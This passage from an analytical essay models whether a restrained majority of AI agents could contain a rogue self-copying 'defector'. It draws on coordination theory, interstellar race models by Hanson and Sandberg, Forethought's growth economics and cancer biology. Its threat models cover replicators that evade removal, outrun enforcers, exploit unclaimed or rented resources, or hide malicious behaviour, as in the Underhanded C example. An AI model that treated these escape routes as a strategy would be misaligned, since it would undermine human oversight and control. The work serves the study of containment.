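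Bostrom writes that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Under such a broad definition, a restrained majority that policed itself worldwide in this way would be a singleton, or close to one. That brings his position much closer to the view that no central authority is needed. The claim that only a singleton can stop the defector then comes close to saying that a worldwide problem needs worldwide coordination.

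A singleton, as defined, arguably has more power than is needed to stop a defector. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively controls matters such as taxation and territory. An agreement that covered only copying might still contain replicators, even if it left states to run everything else and to fight each other. International rules on a single subject are far more common than world governments.

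Whatever the arrangement is called, it must meet two demanding conditions. First, it must cover enough of the world's AI chips. A code that bound 95% of them in January 2026 would have left out the equivalent of about 750,000 H100s, on which a defector could have run without risk of removal while it looked for ways into the rest. Second, the arrangement must survive as its members' values change and free riding slowly weakens policing. A diffuse code may be worse at this than a government with a budget.

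### Permanent alliances and permanent regimes

Bostrom also considers what would happen if property rights broke down and agents fought over resources. Ecologists would expect the less efficient type to die out, but he doubts this, because agents can form alliances, which plants and animals mostly cannot do. Each coalition would want whatever supporters it could get, so restrained agents and fast copiers could end up on the same side.

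Human alliances shift, so an ally who helps win a war may become a victim afterwards. Advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently by letting others inspect their minds and by making their own motives unchangeable. Coalitions would then compete for uncommitted agents, and some restrained agents would join the side that went on to win, on good terms. The winners could not go back on the deal, so the restrained survivors would be safe forever. Bostrom calls this a wasteful detour, since the victorious alliance would be a kind of singleton that everyone could have created without a war. He also has to assume that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone.

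For this to work, restrained agents would need something to offer. They can bargain best while they still control most of the machines, because they would have little to offer after losing nearly all of them.

The scenario also depends on promises that others can check. Assadi discusses a proposal for "treaty bots", machines that two rivals build together to enforce an agreement, and gives an example of what could go wrong. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, asked entrants to write software for inspectors to check whether an object was a nuclear warhead. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons while keeping the real ones.

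Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such tricks by showing each other their source code. Assadi is sceptical, because a neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, learned numbers that may be as opaque to the network as a brain is to its owner. A self-limiting agent could show its weights to everyone and still be unable to prove that it will never defect.

An authority that succeeded in stopping defectors would bring a different danger. Bostrom concedes that a singleton could make an oppressive regime more likely to become global and permanent. A badly run state today may lose people to emigration or territory to rivals, and it can copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's point that a worldwide totalitarian government could let its economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that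 stagnation might even make it more stable.

An authority that can find and shut down any unlicensed copy on any computer can also shut down its critics' agents, and perhaps read their files. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could be minimal and could keep a variety of societies inside it as a safeguard, but its rulers would have to want that. He leaves open whether promoting a singleton now would be wise.

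### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi calls an outcome an "evolutionary future" if competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Any of three conditions could prevent it.

The most obvious common authority is a world government, which could ban practices that nearly everyone dislikes but that give an advantage to those who use them. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies. Assadi replies that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that a world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of the remaining future.

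Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same without a central government. The political economist Elinor Ostrom described how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, dealt with overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them, and each boat moved on by one spot every day. No outside power enforced the rules. The fishery resembled the shared pasture in Hardin's example, except that its users restrained themselves.

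Part of the reason may be that each fisher had a motive to notice an intruder in his own spot. Similarly, a company whose rented machines fill up with rogue copies will notice that its work has slowed down. Nobody has the same motive to watch forgotten accounts and idle computers, so a replicator would spread more easily there. Members of an agreement might also pay deposits that they lose if they break it, a proposal Assadi mentions for climate treaties. Owners of AI agents could do the same, although a deposit would not deter someone who never joined.

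The line between coordination and government is blurry. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation left most power with its members.

A strong defensive advantage removes the need to cooperate, because each group can ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because the islands were long hard to reach. AI agents would have a similar advantage if computers were much easier to protect than to break into. Like secure property rights, this would still leave unclaimed resources open to a defector, and most resources in space may be unclaimed. Hanson and Shulman have modelled races for unclaimed territory.

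If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least as high as the probability that they all fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose someone puts these at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The product is 0.29, so this person should think an evolutionary future at least 29% likely. If the three factors were equal, each would have to be under about 0.37 for the bound to fall below 5%. Assadi recommends no particular numbers and uses the formula to show that dismissing the possibility takes considerable confidence about at least one of the conditions.

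The result is only a lower bound because the conditions may not help even if they hold. For instance, a world government might decide to allow unlimited copying. The factors also have to be conditional probabilities, as written, because states that distrust each other too much to form a world government will probably find other kinds of coordination difficult. Raising the middle factor from 0.7 to 0.85 for this reason increases the bound to 36%.

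Assadi also multiplies by the chance that humanity first avoids extinction or a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI. A 10% chance of such a catastrophe would lower the 29% to 26%. This makes the formula awkward to apply to a rogue replicator, because a sudden takeover by one would count as part of the catastrophe and not as an evolutionary future. The bound is better suited to cases where agents that copy themselves more freely gradually outgrow the others.

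The assumption that nothing else could prevent such a future may also be wrong. Unlimited copying might be a poor competitive strategy, or competition might happen to favour something most people like. If someone gives these possibilities a 20% chance when all three conditions fail, the estimate falls from 0.29 to about 0.24.

### Whether abundance makes cooperation cheap

Coordination would be easier if would-be defectors had little to gain. The engineer Drexler argued in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) that this could happen if AI multiplied the world's resources a thousandfold. A fair share could then make everyone enormously richer, and taking nearly everything would add little to that. Since grabbing more would also risk a war, it would be sensible to settle for a reasonable division.

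The argument assumes that wants become easier to satisfy as wealth grows. A standard way to model this is logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. An unrestrained replicator that cares only about the number of its copies has linear utility, so it values each extra unit of wealth as much as the last.

Suppose two parties each hold half of all resources today, and the total is about to grow. Each can accept half of the new total or fight for 90% of it, and a party that fights and loses keeps only what it has now. Fighting is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above the following levels.

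| Growth in total resources | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% |
| 10 times | 80% | 53% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 times | 96% | 56% |

As resources grow, a party with logarithmic utility needs to be almost certain of victory before it fights, whereas a party with linear utility will still fight whenever its chances are somewhat better than even.

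The result for logarithmic utility holds only if fighting puts the growth itself at risk. If the loser still received 10% of the new total, a party would need a 73% chance of winning to prefer fighting, however large the growth. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a later article with the same title as Drexler's talk, argues that real people are easier to satisfy than the logarithmic model implies. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care much more about getting $200,000 than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. The article also warns that abundance does less to satisfy people who want higher status, and that a desire for power over others remains a problem.

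Assadi points out that diminishing returns to wealth are a fact about present human psychology and may not hold for future decision-makers. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of a person who values 2,000 blissful copies of themselves exactly twice as much as 1,000. It also argues that as wealth grows, spending shifts towards the wants that are hardest to satisfy. Someone who wants a comfortable house and as many copies as possible will buy the house first and spend almost everything else on copies. Abundance could therefore make unlimited copying more common among people and agents with mixed wants.

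Trade also helps less here. Two parties gain a lot from trade when they want different things, or when the same resources can serve both. Forethought considers large gains unlikely between parties whose wants are linear and very specific. A replicator that doesn't care what its copies do could perhaps hire them out to the majority, so that one machine served both sides, but it couldn't do this if it insisted that they do nothing except make more copies.

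One possible response is to build agents with limited wants. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing value, so that they would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such a system had bad goals, people could often pay it a modest amount not to rebel.

The compensation needed to keep an agent from defecting could vary enormously with its utility function. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of reaching a billion copies by defecting, and otherwise ends up with the single copy it started with. With logarithmic utility, it would rather have permission to make one extra copy than take that chance. An agent with linear utility would demand permission for about ten million. Compensation also creates an incentive for extortion, since an owner could threaten to release a replicator unless compensated.

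The training helps only with agents whose developers choose to use it, and the hundredth agent may come from a developer who doesn't. If the majority offered an agent with linear utility a quota of 10,000 copies, the agent would accept only if its chance of reaching a billion copies by defecting were below one in 100,000.

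## Models of expansion: space settlement and economic growth

Taxes, quotas and bargains apply to resources somebody already controls. A defector that builds its copies from unowned resources takes nothing from the majority, and it may soon be too far away for anyone to stop. Most land, machines and power stations on Earth have owners, but almost nothing in space does. A fast-growing economy also creates new resources.

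### Exponential copying in a limited volume

Bostrom wrote that resources can grow only polynomially, which is a strict limit. Nothing travels faster than light, so t years after leaving the solar system a lineage can occupy at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. The sphere's volume is proportional to t³, so it grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. A population with a constant growth rate g therefore grows faster than its territory can after 3/g years, however small g is. At 1% a year, this happens after 300 years.

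A population that doubles every year runs out of room sooner than one that grows more slowly. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), a study of how to settle the universe quickly, uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year in one example. At that density, if each system could support 10³⁰ agents, a million agents doubling every year and spreading at nearly the speed of light would fill every system within reach in about 93 years. If each system could support a million times as many, filling them would take only 21 years longer.

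Once growth depends on travel between stars, a lineage gains little by copying itself faster. Suppose two lineages travel between stars ten light-years apart at half the speed of light, so that each flight takes 20 years. The slower lineage spends two years at each stop building its next ships, and the faster one spends one year. The slower lineage advances ten light-years every 22 years and the faster one every 21, so halving the building time makes a lineage less than 5% faster. If each had its own region of space to expand into, the faster one would hold about 15% more volume. This ratio would stay constant, whereas under exponential growth it would keep rising.

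However, lineages that start from the same place compete for the same stars. If the first lineage to reach a star keeps it, one that is 5% faster could take nearly all of them.

### Hanson's race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out what a race to colonize space would select for. He wanted to know whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy and left it looking as empty as it does now.

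In his model, space is a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed is a vessel that can land at an oasis and build a colony from what it finds there. The colony grows for a time and then launches seeds of its own. Many break down or hit dust on the way, and the longer the flight, the fewer arrive.

Suppose a colony has resources R(s) after s years, a seed costs C to launch, and A(x) seeds must set out for one to survive a flight of x light-years. While free oases are plentiful, each colony founds on average

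G = R(s) / (C × A(x))

new ones. If seeds fly at speed v, the lineage advances x light-years every s + x/v years, leaving aside the time needed to stop.

Suppose each colony launches 1,024 seeds after 20 years, the seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of the remaining seeds are lost with every light-year.

| Length of each flight | New colonies per colony | Speed of advance |
|---|---:|---:|
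| 9 light-years | 2 | 23.7% of light speed |
| 10 light-years | 1 | 25.0% of light speed |
| 11 light-years | 0.5 | 26.2% of light speed |

The lineage that flies nine light-years at a time leaves twice as many descendants per generation as the one that flies ten, but it reaches the frontier too late. The third lineage would be faster still, but its numbers halve each generation and it dies out.

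Whenever frontier colonies have surviving seeds to spare, a variant can pull ahead by launching earlier or flying farther, even though fewer of its seeds survive. This continues until an average of only one seed per colony survives. Tougher seeds would also justify using far more resources. If they perished at half the rate per light-year, 32 would yield as many survivors as 1,024 ordinary seeds over the same distance, so a colony could use up to 32 times the resources on each.

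Competition therefore drives colonists to use everything useful at the frontier to move faster. Those who fall behind keep trying to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks. The winner differs somewhat from an unrestrained replicator as defined earlier, because it could have more surviving copies if it moved more slowly.

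The most important assumption is that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled oases. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If a majority could assign every star an owner in advance and enforce the assignment, a defector would gain nothing by racing. The model also assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that colonies are free to act on them, that selection has enough time to work, and that technology has stopped improving.

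Hanson concedes that he says little about slower colonists who might follow the first wave and live on what it leaves behind. A wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume in the same time, because 0.79³ is 0.49. Agents willing to use slow-growing resources could therefore acquire a great deal, though not the best oases.

### How long the centre can intervene

A decade later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson asked what could prevent the race. If a strong and stable government gave nearly all colonists the same personality, and they all worked to stop their neighbours, their descendants and their own future selves from deviating, they could expand as slowly as they liked. Hanson thinks the outcome depends on a crucial era that starts when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still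 growing or innovating quickly, later ships that are richer and better equipped can overrun the deviants. Once growth and innovation slow, such reprisals become harder and eventually impossible.

A formula from Sandberg shows how much depends on better ships. If a defector leaves at speed v₁ and a pursuer follows d years later at speed v₂, the pursuer draws level after

L = d / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

light-years, with speeds measured as fractions of the speed of light. Suppose the defector leaves at 0.5 and the majority needs 30 years to respond. At a speed of 0.8, the pursuer catches up after 40 light-years. At 0.51, it needs 765 light-years. With the same engines as the defector it never catches up, even if it leaves the next day.

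Even if the majority can reach a defector's colony, it may not be able to remove it. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would require. This is the defensive advantage Assadi describes, but here it protects whoever arrives first, including defectors. Under this assumption, the removal rate for settled colonies would be close to zero. Long-range weapons might still destroy a colony, but the majority would do better to stop the defector before it leaves.

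*Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) considers how fugitives and weaker groups could escape a more powerful group in space. Their most likely options are to flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or to expand in all directions and claim as much as possible. The powerful group could also expand in all directions, to cut off escape before anyone tries it. That would stop a defector, but a majority that did it would no longer be restrained in any ordinary sense.

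Hanson calls this picture his best guess about that part of the future, but he claims only at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. Even if the assumptions are badly wrong, he thinks the analysis gives a simple baseline for comparing other scenarios.

### Expanding first and holding back later

Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, argued in 2012 that a race like this need not eliminate every aim except speed. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, while the Locusts want only to spread as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could spread almost as fast as the Locusts by waiting until they had reached the most distant galaxies before they started building happy societies.

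Until then, their ships would have to carry instructions for what to do later. Shulman suggested that these might add a billionth to the data on board and slow the ships by a trillionth. After ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days' travel at nearly the speed of light. Random differences in the journey would matter far more.

A self-copying probe could plausibly carry extra instructions with almost no added mass. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examined how a civilisation could send such probes to other galaxies, and assumed a replicator weighing 30 grams. At DNA's storage density of about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, a gigabyte of extra instructions would weigh about nine trillionths of a gram, less than a trillionth of the replicator's mass.

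In an infinite universe, even a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. Suppose the two civilisations start d light-years apart, the slower one moves at a fraction k of the faster one's speed, and each star goes to whoever reaches it first. The slower civilisation ends up with a ball of radius

kd / (1 − k²)

and the faster one gets everything outside it. If they start ten light-years apart and the Eudaimonians are 5% slower, their ball has a radius of only 97 light-years. If they are a trillionth slower, the radius is five trillion light-years. But the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond about 16 billion light-years permanently out of reach, so in practice they would get almost exactly half. The handicap would have to be about one part in three billion for the ball's radius to shrink to that distance.

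This is only partly reassuring for self-limiting agents, because the Eudaimonians don't limit themselves during the expansion. A majority that refused to copy itself in that period would lose the race, however good its long-term plans were. To keep up, it would have to suspend its limits at the frontier and make sure they came back into force later.

Agents could, however, limit how many of them live at each star without limiting how many stars they claim. If settled stars take few resources to defend, a small colony may hold its star as securely as a crowded colony would. Hanson's model also partly allows for this, because selection at the frontier works only weakly against lineages that leave a few settlers behind.

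The plan also depends on the colonies continuing to follow their original instructions. Error correction can keep copies of the instructions exact, but agents that learn along the way might interpret them differently or prefer not to follow them. If some colonies stop expanding too early, those that continue will take the remaining stars.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general version of the argument in 2013, quoted in *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013). He argued that an agent has reason to survive, gather resources and stop others from taking everything, whatever it wants for the distant future. He concluded that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness, much as patient investors end up with more wealth than impatient ones. Animals don't behave this way, because they mostly act on short-term drives, and people can't pass their values on exactly.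 Software agents might be able to plan far ahead and copy their values faithfully.

Tomasik accepts that some far-sighted altruists could stay competitive but expects them to remain a minority. Companies and states also act strategically, and he doubts that caring about the next million years gives anyone much advantage over them. Egoists who expect to live forever would be just as patient as altruists. He also notes that human values have drifted considerably under weak evolutionary pressure, and he is wary of theoretical arguments that predict dramatic changes. A later paper, *Should we expect the future to be good*, also disputes the premise that people who care about the long term will have disproportionate influence.

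Tomasik's point about patient egoists applies fully to an unrestrained replicator that tries to make as many copies of itself as possible over all time. Patience would help a majority grow as fast as the replicator but not give the majority an advantage.

### Few generations and little selection

In Hanson's model, seeds make short flights, so selection acts over many generations. A lineage that crosses a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in steps of ten light-years goes through 10,000 generations. A variant that gains 1% on its rivals in each generation ends up ahead by a factor of about 10⁴³.

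By contrast, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the sun's energy would be enough to launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy. After landing, the probes would launch more probes to the stars around them. Each line would reach its final destination in about two generations, so a variant with a 1% advantage per generation would be only 2% ahead. Sandberg draws the same contrast with Hanson, noting that the competitive pressures might then lead to different strategies.

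With so few generations, much depends on what each group starts with. In Sandberg's model, if two groups start at the same time and place, the one with more resources wins, because it can use more energy to send a faster probe to every destination the other has chosen. The weaker group's best chance is to surprise the other, for example by concentrating on a few secret targets. Dust and radiation limit probe speed, and once both groups reach this limit, extra energy gives neither an advantage. A defector with a millionth of the majority's resources would still lose most of the races that the majority chose to enter.

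The majority could lose by neglecting resources close to home. In Sandberg's example, a group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to travel to a destination 200 light-years away at 83% of the speed of light, and arrives after 240 years. A weaker group that can reach only 55% of the speed of light would need 361 years. But if it first spends between 7 and 40 years spreading to nearby stars and pooling their resources, it arrives first, in as little as 214 years. Sandberg says the stronger group made a major strategic mistake by not claiming the nearby stars itself.

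He is less worried than Hanson that a race would waste most of the universe, because even at the highest feasible speeds, probes need resources from only a small part of the space they can reach. But he warns that nobody can enforce an agreement over very large distances, and that settlers who leave without good ground rules could cause enormous waste. This gives a restrained majority another reason to agree on rules before anyone leaves.

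All this work is theoretical. The basic physics is well understood, but the results also depend on guesses about the resources needed to defend a star and about what future agents will want. Hanson's 10,000 generations and Armstrong and Sandberg's two show how much a single engineering assumption can change the conclusion.

### Outgrowing the world from one country

A group might also outgrow everyone else without leaving Earth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

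The main argument is that growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. Today, more output does not quickly produce more workers. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can automate both mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more AI labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect such a large acceleration.

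Under steady exponential growth, a country that starts 50% ahead stays 50% ahead. At 3% a year, that lead equals about 14 years of growth. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but its percentage lead widens as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

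Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it if they traded among themselves. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. The United States and its allies together already have slightly more than half. Forethought considers it plausible that a country leading in AI could pass that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 72%.

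But no country makes everything it needs. Semiconductor production involves essential steps in many countries, so a sudden end to trade could cut everyone's output severely. Forethought thinks a leader might still accept that loss if it expected to recover within weeks or months, or might separate its economy from the others gradually. A supplier such as ASML, the Dutch maker of machines used to print advanced chips, could also demand a large share of the leader's profits or wait to deal with a rival.

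The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, for example to German factories, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales.

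Critics reply that rivals may copy the leader's products too slowly to keep up. If the leader's economy moves at a hundred times today's speed, a product could be obsolete before human engineers abroad have taken it apart. Rivals with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy much faster than human engineers, so the disagreement is largely about how far behind their AI would be.

Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force. A country with nuclear weapons might be able to resist a far larger economy. The United States has an economy roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but it cannot simply dictate to North Korea. A rogue replicator would be in a weaker position than North Korea unless it had a comparable deterrent, since governments could cut off or destroy the data centres it ran on.

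Members of a successful bloc might also turn on each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. A restrained majority faces less of this danger if it pushes out only those who break the limits, because members who keep to them have no reason to expect to be next.

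The other argument concerns unclaimed resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could have an economy far larger than today's world economy. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of that energy, since the others would see what was at stake. But a country that had reached 90% of world output by other means could make a temporary lead permanent by taking 90% of the solar system's resources before its rivals caught up.

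Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A single company would find it harder. If it acquired $1 trillion worth of machines and factories and had nine months before others matched its AI, its physical capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to overtake the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Forethought estimates that capital would double in about a year soon after AGI, though in a later note to the essay it considers faster growth more plausible if AI has first improved much further through software alone.

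A defector that started with $1 million worth of machines would need about 29 doublings to reach $400 trillion, or 29 years at one doubling a year. Even that estimate assumes the rest of the world doesn't grow in the meantime.

### The handicap of being small

If growth accelerates with size, a small defector is at a disadvantage that doesn't exist under constant growth rates. Let Y be a group's total resources, and suppose that

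dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

The coefficient a measures how effectively the group turns resources into more resources, and b measures how strongly growth speeds up with size. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the rate is constant. If b is positive, the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − abY₀^b t)^(1/b)

Forethought's examples use this curve with b equal to 1. Y becomes infinite at time 1/(abY₀^b). No real economy can grow to infinity, so the formula must fail before then, when something else runs out. But if both groups can follow their curves for long enough, the one whose curve reaches infinity earlier outgrows the other.

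Let the defector start with resources D₀ and coefficient a_d, and the majority with M₀ and a_m. The defector's date comes first if a_d D₀^b is greater than a_m M₀^b, or

a_d / a_m > (M₀/D₀)^b

If the defector has 1% of the majority's resources and b is 0.5, the right-hand side is the square root of 100, so the defector needs a coefficient more than ten times the majority's to run away first. Other values of b give the following thresholds.

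| Value of b | Defector has 1% of the majority's resources | Defector has a millionth |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The inequality requires the defector to have the higher growth rate at the start, which is the invasion condition again. When size increases the growth rate, this condition is much harder for a small group to meet, and a group that fails to meet it keeps falling further behind.

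Suppose b is 0.5 and the majority initially grows at 10% a year. A defector with 1% of the majority's resources and five times its coefficient initially grows at 5% a year. After 15 years, the majority has grown sixteenfold and the defector only 2.6-fold, so the defector has fallen from 1% of the majority's size to 0.16%.

The result changes if the majority limits its own growth to zero. The defector then reaches 4% of the majority's size after 20 years and is by then growing at 10% a year, as fast as the majority could if it started again. After that, the majority can outgrow the defector only by raising its coefficient. If the majority stays at zero growth, the defector matches its size after 36 years. As with the containment threshold, the majority has to act while the defector is still small.

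In Forethought's argument, growth accelerates only if output can buy more AI labour, so a cap on the number of agents could have much the same effect as a decision not to grow. Permission to relax the limits in an emergency would help only if the majority noticed the defector in time. Agents might also need that permission for police work.

The majority also has to pool its resources. If it consists of 100 separate economies, each the size of the defector, the defector can outgrow all of them with a coefficient only slightly higher than theirs. If those economies formed ten equal blocs, the defector would need 3.2 times their coefficient. Pooling requires the members to share technology, suppliers and markets, but not ownership.

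A defector may be able to use those markets too. If it can rent the same machines and use the same published software as everyone else, it benefits from the size of the whole economy, and its own small size matters much less. The situation is then close to the case of constant growth rates, where any lasting advantage in growth rate is enough for the defector to overtake the majority eventually. To keep the advantage of its size, the majority would have to stop selling chips, electricity and computing time to the defector. Every cloud company would then have to recognise a rogue copy, even one that pays its bills.

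## Observed cases: cancers, honeybees and high-fertility human groups

Recognising and removing rogue copies is an old problem in biology. Most cells in a body could divide more often than they do, and most worker bees could lay eggs but don't. Occasionally a cell or bee breaks this limit and passes the trait on to its descendants. Biologists have recorded how the other cells and bees respond, and how far such lineages spread.

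### Cancer and the body's defences

An animal's body works only if nearly all of its cells limit their own division. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) describe cancer as a breakdown of this cooperation, in which some cells break shared rules and so leave more descendants. They call this cheating but don't mean that the cells follow a strategy. Cancer cells divide when they should stop, survive when they should die, take more than their share of nutrients and destroy the tissue around them.

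A cell has to get past several layers of defence to do this. Most cells have little ability to divide, except for stem cells, their immediate descendants and cells in a few tissues such as the liver. If a cell starts dividing anyway, internal checks can stop it permanently or make it destroy itself. The immune system can attack the cells that remain, but tumours often benefit from the immune response because inflammation can help them grow.

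Under the standard model of how cancers start, a single cell has to collect a particular set of mutations, many of which disable one of these safeguards. Suppose a tissue has C stem cells, which divide k times a year for T years. If each division causes a given mutation with probability u, and a cancer needs M mutations, the lifetime risk is roughly

C × (ukT)^M

as long as the result is small. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, used this formula to estimate how much extra protection elephants need. The starting point was the rock hyrax, a three-kilogram relative that probably resembles the elephant's early ancestors, with an assumed 0.1% risk of bowel cancer over its reproductive life. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much and stops reproducing at about 65 instead of 11. If bowel cancer took four mutations in both animals,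 the formula would give the average elephant more than 1,600 bowel cancers by that age.

About two extra tumour suppressor genes would bring the elephant's risk back to 0.1%. In this model, each additional mutation that a cancer requires cuts the risk by a factor of about 50, and a cell has to lose both copies of a suppressor gene to disable it. To get the same protection from more accurate copying alone, elephants would need a mutation rate 36 times lower. Extra safeguards against rogue AI agents would reduce risk similarly if they failed independently, but that is doubtful when the agents are identical copies with the same flaws.

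Peto's paradox is the apparent lack of extra cancer in large animals. It is named after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who pointed out that people have 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) analysed records from 263 species and found that larger species do get more cancer. But the increase was smaller than their size would suggest, especially in birds and mammals whose ancestors had evolved larger bodies quickly. For example, the Asian elephant's expected cancer rate was that of an animal a tenth of its size.

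Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) reply in *Paradoxical indeed* that this supports Peto, who had asked why cancer did not rise in proportion to the number of cells. Lynch (2025) argues in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that the strict claim that size makes no difference now looks false, but the looser claim that large animals get less cancer than expected still holds. The strict claim may remain unsettled for some time, because Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* that the link between size and tumours depends on which dataset they used. The looser claim matters more for self-limiting agents, because it means that a group can grow enormously without a proportional rise in successful defection, provided its defences improve too.

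Elephants are the usual example of improved cancer defenses. The gene TP53 helps damaged cells destroy themselves, and people born with a defective copy have about a 90% lifetime risk of cancer, according to *Peto's Paradox*. Elephants have 20 copies of the gene, compared with one in humans. *TP53 copy number expansion* reports that the number of copies rose as elephants' ancestors grew larger, and that elephant cells are unusually quick to self-destruct when radiation or chemicals damage their DNA.

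Nunney doubts that the extra copies explain much of elephants' resistance to cancer. The original TP53 protein in elephants has 390 amino acids. The ancestor of the 19 extra copies could produce only the first 157, and 14 of the copies now produce 88 or fewer. The number of copies also fits what random duplication would produce even if they did not benefit the elephant. One or a few might still help, but the number of copies is a poor measure of how well the safeguard works.

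Cancer rates vary widely between species. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* found tumours, including benign ones, in 63% of ferrets but in fewer than 1.3% of common porpoises. Natural selection strengthens defences mainly against cancers that strike before an animal has finished reproducing, so a species can survive with rather poor defences.

All these figures come from lineages whose defences worked well enough. Animals that grew large before they had adequate defences would have left few descendants, so we can't count them now. The first large populations of AI agents may be more like those animals than like elephants, because their defences will not have been shaped by millions of years of selection.

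### Cancers that outlive their hosts

An ordinary cancer dies with its host, even if it overcomes every defence. A few cancers have outlived their hosts by spreading to other animals. *Approaches and methods to study wildlife cancer* counts fourteen such lineages in the wild: one in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and eleven in clams and other bivalves. There are probably more that nobody has found.

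The dog cancer began in a single animal between about 4,000 and 8,500 years ago, according to *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, and it spreads mainly through mating. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* reports it in at least 90 countries. Dogs usually survive it. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* reviews experiments in which the tumour grows for one to three months and then stops growing or shrinks, although it can kill puppies and dogs with weak immune systems. The cancer has therefore persisted for thousands of years while usually having only months to spread from one dog to another.

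The dog cancer has neither taken over nor disappeared, so its copying and removal rates must roughly balance. Cutting the copying rate can be enough to make the cancer decline. It was once widespread in the United Kingdom but became less common as free-roaming dogs disappeared, according to *Transmission of canine transmissible venereal tumour between two dogs*. Infected dogs met fewer others, so the cancer could decline without any improvement in the dogs' immune systems.

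The tumour lineage has repeatedly picked up new mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, from the dogs it infects, probably because its own accumulate harmful mutations over long-term copying. An AI lineage would not need replacements for this reason, because software can check a copied file against the original.

The first devil cancer has done far more damage to its hosts. It emerged around 1986, according to *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils*, and biologists discovered it ten years later. Devils spread it by biting each other, and it kills nearly every devil it infects. A devil's immune system would normally reject cells from another animal, but these tumour cells seem to switch off many of the surface molecules that would mark them as foreign. *Complex associations between cancer progression and immune gene expression* reports that the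 devil population has fallen by 68% over about 30 years.

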